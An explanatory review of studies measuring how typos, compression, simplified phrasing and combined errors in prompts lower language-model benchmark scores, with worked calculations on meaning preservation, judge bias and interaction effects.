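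Each model's loss is at most eight questions out of 300, too few to distinguish from chance. The average also combines different tasks. Models lost about 2 points on the exam questions and half a point on the tweets, perhaps because a tweet contains few medical terms to replace.

A seemingly harmless word swap can change a model's answer. In an exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the program reworded the names of laboratory tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then switched from the right option to a wrong one, while the other two models still answered correctly. According to Zhao and Yang, this kind of rewording can break the link between the terms in a question and those in its answer options.

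Replacing terms from a list also reproduces only part of how a patient would write. Someone without medical training may leave out a test result or the order in which symptoms appeared, and this experiment removed neither.

### When compression loses the problem

Hu and colleagues found that the function-word operator lowered accuracy by 0.2% relative to clean questions, too little to distinguish from zero. Compression lowered it by 24.1%, or 15.3 percentage points, the largest loss of their seventeen operators. Compression shortened questions by 38% on average, while the function-word operator removed only an occasional word that a reader can restore from the sentence.

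Deleted articles and prepositions are sometimes harder to restore. "The price rose to 20 dollars" and "the price rose by 20 dollars" both become "the price rose 20 dollars", which most people would read as "rose by". Results from deleting a few function words therefore don't show that deleting all of them preserves the meaning.

Part of the loss from compression comes from questions that changed their meaning. A language model acting as judge found that 73% of the compressed questions still asked the same thing, and on those the loss was 14.9%. If the remaining 27% were equally hard to begin with, a rough calculation gives their loss, x:

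0.73 × 14.9 + 0.27 × x = 24.1, so x ≈ 49

Accuracy on the altered questions would then have fallen by about half, accounting for a little over half of the total loss. This estimate depends on how reliable the judge is, and the judge, Qwen2.5 7B, also wrote the compressed questions. The filter also gives a strange result when the question is moved ahead of the facts. This edit only reorders sentences, yet it lowers accuracy by 3.0% overall and by 23.3% on the items judged unchanged.

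Hu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to reordering, since the compressed versions often put the question first. But moving the question in the clean maths problems lowered scores by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, while compression lowered them by 22.6 to 26.3. The amount of text removed seems to matter more. When the same model tidied the same spoken transcripts but was told to keep the facts in order, the questions averaged 47 words instead of 26, and scores fell by 4.5 points instead of 15.3.

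How much compression lowers scores also depends on the task. Scores fell by 14.4 points on the programming problems, but by only 1.3 and 2.6 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The unaltered answer options may supply much of the information removed from the question. In a maths problem, every number and every link between numbers has to come from the question.

The best available dividing line between harmless and harmful simplification is whether the prompt still states each fact the answer depends on and how the facts fit together. When it does, models mostly answer correctly, even if the wording is blunt, plain or ungrammatical. They fail when a fact or a link disappears, and a link can be a single word, like the "as" between Joe and Robert. An experimenter can check for this before running any model by listing what the answer needs. For Miguel, the list is 2 pads, per week, 30 sheets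 per pad, 4 weeks, and a total in sheets. If a reader can fill in the whole list from a simplified version, that version tests how well a model handles short or plain wording.

A simplified prompt that omits needed information tests how the assistant handles the omission, so it needs separate scoring. If the prompt is "2 pads a week. How many sheets in 4 weeks?", a good assistant might ask how many sheets a pad has, and an answer key that accepts only 240 would mark that reply wrong.

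## Checking that generated errors are realistic and keep the meaning

An injected error should pass two checks. A person should be able to make it by accident, because otherwise the experiment doesn't measure the cost of ordinary mistakes. The altered prompt should also still ask the original question, because otherwise the answer key no longer applies. An error can pass one check and fail the other, as these changes to the Miguel question show:

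| | Same question | Question changed or lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible slip | "paoer" for "paper" | "39 sheets" for "30 sheets" |
| Implausible slip | "pap!er" for "paper" | "k0 sheets" for "30 sheets" |

The two checks can also conflict, since protecting numbers keeps the answer key valid but rules out slips like "39 sheets".

### Asking people whether the errors look natural

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares MulTypo with the simpler generator that ignores keyboard layout, using 30 sentences per language from a translation benchmark. Each generator altered 15 of the sentences, with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% used equally often. At least 15 people per language, most of them paid crowdworkers, marked each sentence as natural or unnatural. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then did the same task ten times. The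 table shows the average number of sentences marked natural, out of 15, for seven of the twelve languages.

| Language | People: MulTypo | People: ignoring layout | Gemini: MulTypo | Gemini: ignoring layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 10.0 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Armenian | 10.2 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
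| Tamil | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

People rated MulTypo's sentences significantly more natural in every language except Arabic, but even in English they rejected a third of them. This is partly because two-thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, and ratings fell as the rate rose. MulTypo's typos would probably look more natural at everyday rates.

The instructions may have favoured MulTypo. They defined natural typos as realistic mistakes on a physical keyboard and gave neighbouring keys as an example, which is the rule MulTypo follows. The test also included no sentences with real typos for comparison. If English speakers would accept only 10 or 11 of 15 such sentences, MulTypo's typos are almost as convincing as real ones, but if they would accept 14, MulTypo's are much less convincing.

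Gemini preferred the same generator as the human raters in every language except Arabic, but by different margins. For example, it accepted almost none of the Armenian sentences from the simpler generator, whereas people accepted about a third. Because the ten runs came from one model rather than ten raters, a significant difference shows only that Gemini's preference is consistent.

Chen and colleagues inspected all of the roughly 12,400 prompts that their program had altered. The program had applied 18 kinds of change and three combinations to the 164 HumanEval problems and to 427 from MBPP, another set of Python exercises. Two of the researchers separately recorded whether each change was "effective", meaning that it was of the intended kind and affected the English description, not the code, and whether it was "natural", meaning that the prompt looked like something a programmer might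 write.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective, average | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Natural, average | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Lowest effectiveness | 51.2% (rephrased sentences) | 73.5% (synonyms) |
| Lowest naturalness | 21.3% (synonyms) | 41.2% (synonyms) |

Neither label indicates whether a change keeps the meaning. For example, the change from "odd digits" to "queer digits" counted as effective because the program had replaced a word with a listed synonym.

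### Comparing generated errors with real ones

Human ratings of realism depend on what people believe errors look like. Researchers can instead check whether a system scores the same on generated errors as on real ones at the same error rate. If it does, the generator gives a usable estimate of how much real errors lower the score, even if raters find its errors unrealistic.

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) made an early comparison of real and generated errors. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts, and substituted one for every word that had a recorded error. They also generated errors by swapping two letters in a word or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows results for a German-to-English system that they trained themselves, first on clean text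 and then on text with errors. The scores are BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Test text | German words altered | Trained on clean text | Trained on keyboard errors | Trained on real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | none | 34.8 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| Swapped letters | all with four or more letters | 9.3 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Keyboard errors | all | 6.4 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
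| Real errors | 40% | 14.0 | 13.9 | 34.6 |

Real errors lowered the score of the system trained on clean text the least, but they altered only 40% of the words. The score fell by 20.8 points with real errors, or about 0.5 for each 1% of words altered, and by 28.4 points with keyboard errors, or about 0.3 for each 1%. Real errors therefore did nearly twice as much damage per altered word, although this comparison exaggerates the difference because a score close to zero cannot fall much further.

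Training on keyboard errors did not help at all with real ones. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors and classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as missing letters. None of their generators deliberately produced either kind. The high score after training on real errors probably overstates what the system learned, because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings, which covered only 1,344 German words.

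A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), added letter deletions and insertions to the training mix. This recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real errors, so a generator that doesn't drop letters, like HIVE's, omits an important type of error. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a translation test built from Reddit comments, which depart from standard text in several ways besides spelling.

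MulTypo's developers ran a similar comparison on a recent model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. They injected real errors from WikiTypo, the collection of one-letter Wikipedia edits, at the same nominal rates as the two generators. They conclude that MulTypo's effects generally lie between those of the simpler generator and WikiTypo, and treat this as support for its realism. However, this pattern appears in only two of their 15 comparisons (five tasks at three rates). In 12, MulTypo did the least harm of the three. The table shows the average absolute difference, in points, between each generator's score and WikiTypo's.

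| Typo rate | MulTypo | Ignoring layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 8.8 | 2.3 |

The generator that people found less natural therefore matched the effect of Wikipedia errors about as well as MulTypo did at the two lower rates, and much better at 70%. The largest gap between MulTypo and WikiTypo was in maths at 70%, where Gemma scored 38.8 with MulTypo and 16.4 with WikiTypo.

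Similar scores don't make the simpler generator realistic, because WikiTypo also contains edits that aren't typos. Examples from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues include the French "veut" for "veux", a wrong verb ending, and a Hindi sentence in which a word meaning "keep" replaces "and". Such substitutions can change the question while leaving every word correctly spelled. The scores could therefore be similar for different reasons, with one set of errors garbling words and the other changing the meaning.

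Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, also found WikiTypo unusually harmful. Across six open-weight models and four sets of maths problems, it lowered accuracy by about 8%, more than random punctuation or typos from the R²ATA collection did. This is odd because WikiTypo contains ordinary errors, while an attack program made the R²ATA typos by targeting the most important words.

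They also had each model answer a question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy, averaged over clean and noisy questions, rose from 65.8% to 77.4%, but the gap between clean text and WikiTypo remained. Voting corrects occasional reasoning errors, but it can't help when a substituted word has changed the question, because the model then solves the wrong problem every time. Changed questions could therefore explain the remaining gap, but so could typos that a model always misreads.

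### Whether the prompt still asks the same question

Liu and colleagues checked by hand whether altered prompts kept their meaning. They drew 45 prompts from six benchmarks and altered each one separately with MulTypo at three rates and with the second-language rewriting program in eight settings. Two members of the team compared every altered prompt with its original, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a prompt as keeping its "core content" only if it retained both the overall meaning and the information needed to do the task. The team repeated the check on a smaller sample of prompts with both alterations.

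| Alteration | Prompts checked | Core content kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos at 10% | 45 | 88.3% |
| Typos at 40% | 45 | 76.7% |
| Typos at 70% | 45 | 63.3% |
| Second-language rewriting | 45 in each setting | 60.0% to 73.3% |
| Both, typos at 10% | 96 | 91.7% |
| Both, typos at 40% | 96 | 79.2% |
| Both, typos at 70% | 96 | 70.8% |

At 10% typos, prompts that were both rewritten and given typos kept their meaning more often than prompts that were only rewritten. Typos cannot restore meaning lost in rewriting, so the difference must come mainly from the choice of prompts. The 96 prompts with both alterations were versions of only 12 originals, which evidently kept their meaning after rewriting at least 18 points more often than the 45 did. The typo rates are also rough. Each benchmark counts equally and three supplied only five prompts each, so a single prompt can move a rate by 3.3 points.

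Typos at a 10% rate, which is common for phone users, damaged more than one prompt in ten. This is surprising because MulTypo never alters numbers. The damage may occur because some prompts depend on exact wording. IFEval, one of the six benchmarks, uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions. If a prompt requires the word "paper" and a typo turns it into "papre", a model that writes "papre" fails the check.

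Losing core content doesn't always make a prompt unanswerable. At the 70% rate, GPT-5.2 still answered 91% of the GSM8K questions correctly. If only 63.3% of those questions had kept their core content, it would also have needed to answer at least three-quarters of the damaged ones correctly. Either typos damage maths questions much less than the other prompts, or the model can recover text that the raters considered lost.

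### How broken prompts inflate a loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program alters 200 questions and changes the meaning of 40:

| | Questions | Right when clean | Right when altered | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning kept | 160 | 136 (85%) | 128 (80%) | 5 points |
| Meaning lost | 40 | 24 (60%) | 4 (10%) | 50 points |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 132 (66%) | 14 points |

The overall loss is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

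0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 4 + 10 = 14 points

Ten of the 14 points come from questions that no longer match their answer key, so a researcher who reports all 14 as the model's sensitivity to errors overstates it almost threefold.

The remedy is to calculate both scores on the 160 preserved questions, which gives a loss of 85 − 80 = 5 points. Comparing the altered score on those 160 with the clean score on all 200 would give 80 − 80 = 0, missing the loss because the preserved questions were easier to begin with.

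A useful report gives the share of noisy prompts that keep their original meaning, the drop in score on all prompts, and the drop on only the prompts that keep their meaning, with the clean score recalculated for that subset. Researchers should choose the subset before any model answers the prompts, because discarding the prompts that models got wrong would remove the effect they want to measure.

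### What filtering leaves out

Even a perfect filter changes which prompts the result covers. It removes those with the most damaging errors, so the remaining ones contain milder errors than the stated rate suggests. It may also remove short prompts more often than long ones, which tend to repeat information. The 5-point loss in the example was therefore measured on questions that were easier and less badly damaged.

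Filtering also complicates comparisons between error rates. Different prompts survive at each rate, so a curve drawn through the filtered results would partly reflect the change of questions. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only prompts that survive at every rate, but few may remain. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures for typos, between 28% and 63% of prompts, or about 57 to 127 of 200, could be preserved at all three rates. Liu and colleagues leave an analysis restricted to such matched sets for future work.

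Chen and colleagues edited ineffective or unnatural prompts by hand instead of discarding them. In the "queer digits" prompt, they restored "odd" and replaced "product" with "multiplication". Editing by hand keeps every problem in the test, but some errors then come from the researchers' judgement rather than a program others can rerun. It is also a lot of work for 12,400 prompts.

### How far to trust the raters and the judge

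Two raters can agree often by chance when most prompts are acceptable. If each accepts 90% of them at random, they agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and Chen and colleagues report a value of 0.74 for their inspection. If both raters accepted 90% of prompts, they would have agreed on about 95%. Liu and colleagues had a third person settle disagreements but don't report how often the first two agreed on the prompts.

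Their raters also saw the original beside the altered version, which makes a garbled word easier to recognise. A stricter test would show people only the altered prompt and ask them to restate the question or answer it. The raters in both studies were members of the research teams, so they knew what the alterations were meant to preserve.

A language model can check far more prompts than people can. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B judge whether each rewritten question kept the original's meaning. They told it to ignore wording, fillers and the order of the facts, and to reject a rewrite that reversed a relationship, changed a limit such as "at least", or dropped a condition. The share it accepted ranged from 73% for compressed questions to 94% for prepared talk. Qwen2.5 7B had also written most of the rewrites, so it may have missed errors by misreading the same sentences again.

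The judge sometimes accepts rewrites that change a question's meaning. Hu and colleagues sorted 20 casual-speech failures by hand, all of which the judge had accepted, and three (15%) had changed meaning. The judge's error rate over all accepted questions is probably lower, because a changed question is more likely to end up among the failures. The sample contains only accepted rewrites, so it doesn't show how often the judge rejects good ones.

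The judge probably also accepted an unrepresentative set of questions when it checked prompts that put the question before the facts, since the loss there was almost eight times larger on accepted items than on all items. Running the judge on edits known to preserve meaning is an easy way to detect this kind of bias.

Hu and colleagues say their rule-based operators preserve meaning "by construction". Liu and colleagues' ratings are a reason to doubt this, since MulTypo is also rule-based. The judge also seems to have rejected some of HIVE's keyboard errors, because the loss from neighbouring-key errors fell from 5.0% to 4.6% when only accepted items were counted.

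Researchers also use models to grade open-ended answers, and a bias in the grading model can look like an effect of noise. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, Liu and colleagues compared a model's grades with people's on a scale from 0 to 5, using 24 answers per condition. The two sets of grades correlated moderately across all 96 answers (0.44). Compared with people, the model graded answers to clean prompts 0.37 points higher and answers to prompts with typos 0.32 points lower.

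If that pattern held generally, the grader alone would make typos appear to cause a loss of about 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.22 for GPT-5.2 at the 70% typo rate. The samples are too small to establish the bias, since the interval for clean prompts includes zero, but they show that a grader needs to be checked separately on clean and altered prompts.

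## Combining several error types in one prompt

Most of the experiments so far add one kind of error at a time, but a user in a hurry can mistype one word, drop another and skip the full stop in a single sentence. In Chen and colleagues' survey of programmers, 45 of the 52 valid respondents (86.5%) thought that several categories of error can occur in one prompt, seven weren't sure and nobody disagreed. Twenty-nine people listed a total of 144 combinations, 80 of them different, and only three came up more than five times. The survey is therefore good evidence that errors occur together, but it doesn't reliably show which combinations are common.

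Chen and colleagues tested those three, which all pair a neighbouring-key typo with another small error. They ran six coding models, now long out of date, on the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP. With clean prompts, 31.8% of the generated programs passed every test on HumanEval and 47.1% on MBPP. The table shows how many percentage points each change lowered these pass rates, averaged over the six models.

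| Change | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Extra space between words | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Repeated letter | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Missing letter | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Typo and extra space | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Typo and repeated letter | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Typo and missing letter | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Every pair caused a smaller loss than the sum of its two separate losses, but in the pairs the program applied each kind of error at half its usual frequency. If losses are proportional to the number of errors, a pair's loss should be the average of its two separate losses, which comes to 1.15 points over the six comparisons. The measured average was 1.13, so the results don't show that the errors weaken each other's effects.

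Experimenters can halve the rate of each error type to test whether a mixture does more harm than the same total amount of one type. To measure the effect on someone who makes both types of error at their normal rates, they instead have to keep both at those rates and compare the result with each type alone.

### Four versions of every question

The standard design gives a model four versions of each question: clean, with error A, with error B, and with both. Liu and colleagues used it to combine second-language rewriting with typos, and they summarise the result in an interaction score:

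δ = (loss from A + loss from B) − loss from A and B together

A score of zero means the losses are additive. A positive score means the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the individual losses (subadditive), and a negative score means it is larger (superadditive).

Here is the calculation for two of their models on GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark. Error A is the rewriting program's Arabic-informed setting, and error B is MulTypo's typos at a 70% rate.

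| | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 96.8% | 76.9% |
| Rewritten | 71.7% | 54.5% |
| Typos | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Both | 64.6% | 37.2% |
| Loss from rewriting | 25.1 | 22.4 |
| Loss from typos | 5.8 | 18.8 |
| Sum of the two losses | 30.9 | 41.2 |
| Loss from both | 32.2 | 39.7 |
| δ | −1.3 | +1.5 |

The same score can be calculated by subtracting the points lost to typos on prompts rewritten in simplified English from the points lost on clean prompts. For GPT-5.2, typos took 5.8 points off the clean prompts and 7.1 off the rewritten ones (71.7 − 64.6), and 5.8 − 7.1 = −1.3. Typos therefore did slightly more harm to GPT-5.2 on the rewritten prompts. They did slightly less harm to Llama on those prompts, 17.3 points against 18.8 on the clean ones.

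### What Liu and colleagues found

The full experiment covers GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on six benchmarks. The researchers rewrote each prompt in eight settings, named after first languages, and added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. They tested each model on 36 versions of every benchmark: one clean, eight rewritten, three with typos and 24 with both. The combined versions produced 576 interaction scores.

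Three of the benchmarks have fixed answers: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (maths) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. The researchers altered the questions but left the answer options unchanged. The other three are open-ended. A program checks the answers in IFEval. A language model grades the answers in MT-Bench from 0 to 5, and a language model decides whether each answer in AlpacaFarm beats a fixed reference answer.

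The table gives the average δ in percentage points, or in grades for MT-Bench. The GSM8K figures for individual models and the MMLU average are derived from the published results. A dash means that Liu and colleagues give only the overall figure.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +11.2 | +3.2 |
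| GSM8K | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag | – | – | – | – | +0.9 |
| IFEval | – | – | – | – | +1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | −2.7 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| MT-Bench (grades) | −0.06 | −0.15 | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Two types of error together were almost always worse than either alone. On GSM8K, this held in 94 of the 96 combinations, and both exceptions were at the 10% typo rate. Most of the interaction scores were small, though. Liu and colleagues describe the combined losses on MMLU as subadditive, meaning smaller than the sum of the separate losses, but nearly all of that effect comes from Llama 3 8B. The other three models lost almost exactly the sum.

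The individual accuracies are easiest to check on GSM8K. The paper reports a standard deviation of 5.7 points for the interaction scores on this benchmark, which can't be right, because the published accuracies give scores between −3.1 and +4.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The losses on GSM8K are therefore closer to additive than the paper suggests. At the 10% rate, typos lowered the four models' accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on clean prompts and by 0.6 to 1.7 points on rewritten ones, so the rewriting accounts for almost all of the combined loss.

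These small scores are also quite imprecise. A single loss compares two accuracies, but δ combines four. If the four have independent errors of similar size, the standard error of δ is 1.4 times that of a single loss, and measuring it equally well takes about twice as many questions. The eight rewriting settings also aren't independent measurements, because at a given typo rate they all share one clean score and one typo-only score. A lucky draw of typos therefore moves all eight interaction scores in the same direction.

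Which of the two errors does more harm depends on the task. On GSM8K, rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by an average of 19.6 points and typos at 70% lowered it by 5.8. On IFEval, the same model lost 14.1 points to rewriting and 25.5 to typos, probably because a typo can hit a word that the checking program looks for. Some of the loss from rewriting comes from questions that human raters found had lost essential information. The model usually gets such a question wrong even before typos are added, which raises δ.

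AlpacaFarm is the only benchmark on which all four models had negative scores. For Llama 3 8B at the 70% rate, rewriting alone lowered performance by 9.6 points and typos alone by 11.5, a sum of 21.1, but together they lowered it by 24.4. This looks like a real but modest superadditive effect. The grader is a weakness of this result, since it agreed with human judges on 72% of a sample of comparisons.

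On MT-Bench the grader is a bigger problem. Besides grading answers to clean prompts 0.37 higher than people did and answers to prompts with typos 0.32 lower, it graded answers to both the rewritten and the combined prompts 0.03 lower. The interaction score equals the clean grade minus the two single-error grades plus the combined grade, so these biases would add up to:

0.37 + 0.03 + 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.69

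That is more than four times the largest interaction measured for any model on this benchmark. The comparison with people used few answers, and different ones in each condition, so 0.69 is a very rough estimate. Even a much smaller bias would be enough to turn a superadditive result into a subadditive one.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Adding up percentage points is only one way of predicting the combined loss. Another is to ask what share of the right answers each error leaves intact. Typos left Llama 3 8B with 58.1 of its original 76.9 points, or 75.6%. If they spare the same share of the answers that survived the rewriting, the combined accuracy should be:

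54.5 × 0.756 ≈ 41.2

The third way uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Llama's odds were 3.33 on clean prompts, 1.20 on rewritten ones and 1.39 with typos. Typos multiplied the odds by 1.39 ÷ 3.33, or 0.417. Multiplying the odds for rewritten prompts by the same factor gives about 0.50, which is an accuracy of 33.3%. Statisticians would call this additive in log-odds, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms.

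| Expected accuracy on the combined prompts | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses add in percentage points | 65.9% | 35.7% |
| Typos spare the same share of right answers | 67.4% | 41.2% |
| Typos multiply the odds by the same factor | 45.9% | 33.3% |
| Measured | 64.6% | 37.2% |

Llama scored 37.2%. That is better than expected in points and in log-odds, so the errors look subadditive, but worse than expected as a ratio, so they look superadditive. For GPT-5.2, the combined effect is superadditive in points and as a ratio, but strongly subadditive in log-odds. Its log-odds prediction is so low because typos nearly tripled its wrong answers, from 3.2% to 9.0%. That lowers accuracy by only 5.8 points near the top of the scale, but the same change in the odds lowers it by about 26 points from 71.7%.

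The choice between points and ratios also changes the general conclusion. In points, the four models' average δ values on GSM8K at the 70% rate range from −1.5 to +2.1. All four models did 2.4 to 4.0 points worse than the ratio prediction.

The best of the three scales depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more wrong answers users will get. The ratio suits a researcher who wants to know whether the two errors act independently, since each would then leave a fixed share of correct answers correct. Logistic regression, a common method for analysing right-or-wrong answers, uses log-odds, so its interaction term can have the opposite sign to δ. If a paper reports all four accuracies, readers can calculate the interaction on any of these scales.

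The first two scales differ by the product of the two losses divided by the clean accuracy. For Llama, the difference is 22.4 × 18.8 ÷ 76.9, or 5.5 points. With two losses of 5 points from a clean accuracy of 80%, the difference would be only 0.3 points. The choice between these two scales therefore matters mostly in stress tests.

### Floors and ceilings

Errors can look subadditive simply because a score can't fall without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and that each of two errors alone lowers this to 35%. The losses add up to 50 points, which predicts an accuracy of 10%. But a model that understood nothing and guessed would still get about 25%, so δ would be at least about +15 however much the errors impaired its understanding. This floor effect may explain Llama's +11.2 on MMLU. Liu and colleagues caution that their scores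 have upper and lower limits, and they treat δ as descriptive, not as evidence about how the model works.

A ceiling effect, by contrast, can make the combined loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. A strong model finds many questions easy enough to answer correctly even when the prompt is somewhat damaged. On a benchmark of such questions, it might score 98% on clean prompts, 96% with error A, 96% with error B and 88% with both. The separate losses add up to 4 points, but the combined loss is 10. Each error alone uses up some of the model's tolerance, which the benchmark can't measure, and the larger loss appears only when the two errors together exceed that tolerance.

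When Hu and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, accuracy stayed flat up to about 12%. Two typing errors that each affect 8% of the words could therefore seem harmless separately but reduce accuracy together, simply because they add up to 16%. This is a reason to compare a mixture with the same total amount of a single error type, as well as with the smaller amount of each error alone.

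### Mixtures in a dialogue test

Dong and colleagues ran an earlier test of mixed errors on slot filling, the task of marking details in a request. They used a program to add typos, speech errors and irrelevant text to a standard set of requests. On the clean requests, ChatGPT had an F1 score of 59.7 and the older text-davinci-003 had 31.2. The table compares the sum of the losses from each error type alone with the loss measured when the types were combined.

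| Mixture | ChatGPT: sum | ChatGPT: measured | davinci: sum | davinci: measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and speech errors | 42.4 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Speech errors and irrelevant text | 38.9 | 28.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Typos and irrelevant text | 31.6 | 33.3 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| All three | 56.4 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 12.4 |

When prompts contained both typos and speech errors, ChatGPT lost about 10 points less than the sum of its losses from each error type alone. Scale doesn't fully explain this result, because the ratio method predicts a score of 24.6 and ChatGPT scored 27.6. The result also held when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. For text-davinci-003, the loss from the same mixture exactly equaled the sum of the separate losses.

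The third row looks superadditive for both models, but its typos may differ from those in the single-error condition. The results table labels them differently from the typos in the other pairs, with an abbreviation that suggests they target the names the model has to find. If so, they are harsher than the typos tested alone, and the sum of the separate effects underestimates the effect to expect from the pair.

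ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 with two errors and 26 with all three, so the third error lowered its score by at most 5 points. The details it could still mark by then were probably easy ones that almost no noise affects. Both models are now obsolete and scored low even on clean text, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to current systems.

### Typos on top of reworded prompts

The largest apparent interaction comes from Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *E-Bench*, a test of how well chat models cope with the way people phrase things. They took 805 requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats that of an older model. They had GPT-4 paraphrase 200 of them, shorten another 200 and make another 200 more colloquial. They then added "typing attacks", about one edit in every ten words, to the reworded requests and to the remaining 205, which had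 not been reworded.

Averaged over six models, the attacks cost 11.9 points on requests in their original wording. On requests that were already reworded they cost far more:

| Rewording | Win rate, original | Win rate, reworded | Win rate, reworded with typing attack | Further loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrased | 81.9% | 77.1% | 44.6% | 32.5 |
| Shortened | 80.8% | 76.7% | 45.8% | 31.0 |
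| Colloquial | 81.5% | 75.0% | 49.8% | 25.2 |

Rewording appears to more than double the harm that typos do, but the experiment has only part of the four-condition design. Nobody added the attacks to the original wording of the same 600 requests, so there is no matched typo-only score and δ can't be calculated. The 205 requests were a random sample, so they are a reasonable stand-in on average, and chance differences between requests are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

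A difference in the attacks could explain it. Zhang and colleagues used attack programs, including TextBugger, that change whole words as well as letters, and these may have damaged the paraphrased requests more. The results for GPT-4 make this plausible. Paraphrasing alone lowered its win rate by only 1.2 points, from 95.5% to 94.3%. The attacks then lowered it by another 36.3 points on the paraphrases, compared with 5.3 points on the original requests. GPT-4 handled the paraphrases almost as well as the originals, so it seems unlikely that paraphrasing made one edit in ten words seven times as harmful. *E-Bench* is therefore weak evidence that ordinary typos and casual wording reinforce each other.

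### Two imitation users

Schmidtová and colleagues combined error types to imitate particular kinds of users. Their "lazy user" writes translation requests in a casual register with spelling errors, and their "L2" user, a learner of English, combines spelling errors with simplified phrasing. Each profile crosses ten rates of spelling error with two levels of wording, for 20 settings. As in their tests of single errors, they report the correlation between an altered prompt's similarity to the original and translation quality.

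| Errors | Prompt with headings | Long literal prompt | Short labelled prompt | One plain sentence | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Casual register | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| Both ("lazy user") | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simplified phrasing | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.67 | 0.18 |
| Spelling and simplified phrasing ("L2") | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

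They conclude that errors compound each other's effects because the lazy user's average correlation, 0.65, is higher than that of either of its parts. Even taken at face value, the table gives this little support. The lazy user's correlation is higher than those of both parts for two of the four prompts and falls between them for the other two. The learner's average is lower than that of spelling errors alone.

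A higher correlation wouldn't show that errors compound, just as it couldn't rank the single errors by harm. Prompts with two kinds of error spread over a wider range of similarity than prompts with one, and a wider range raises the correlation even if the harm per unit of change stays the same. If the slope and the scatter around the line don't change, a correlation of 0.49 becomes 0.65 when the range is about one and a half times as wide. Adding two levels of casual wording to ten levels of misspelling could easily widen it that much.

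A direct test would choose one rate of spelling error and one level of casual wording, then compare translation quality under the clean prompt, each error alone and both together. Their design already includes the prompts for all four conditions, but without that comparison, the claim that casual wording and misspellings compound remains untested.

### Which error to add first

Two operators can produce different text depending on which runs first. Suppose one operator swaps words for sound-alikes and another adds typos. If the typo operator runs first and turns "week" into "wek", the sound-alike operator no longer finds "week" to replace with "weak".

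The order matters more when one of the operators is a language model. A model told to shorten a question may correct its typos or drop the misspelled words. The "combined" prompt would then contain few typos, and adding them would appear to do no further harm. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding typos after the rewriting. This order also matches how people type, since they choose their words before they mistype them.

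Dictated prompts go through a different sequence of changes. The speaker hesitates, the speech recogniser mishears a word, and a dictation tool may then rewrite the transcript. An experiment that imitates this should add fillers first, then sound-alike words, and run the rewriting model last, because real dictation tools rewrite transcripts that already contain these errors.

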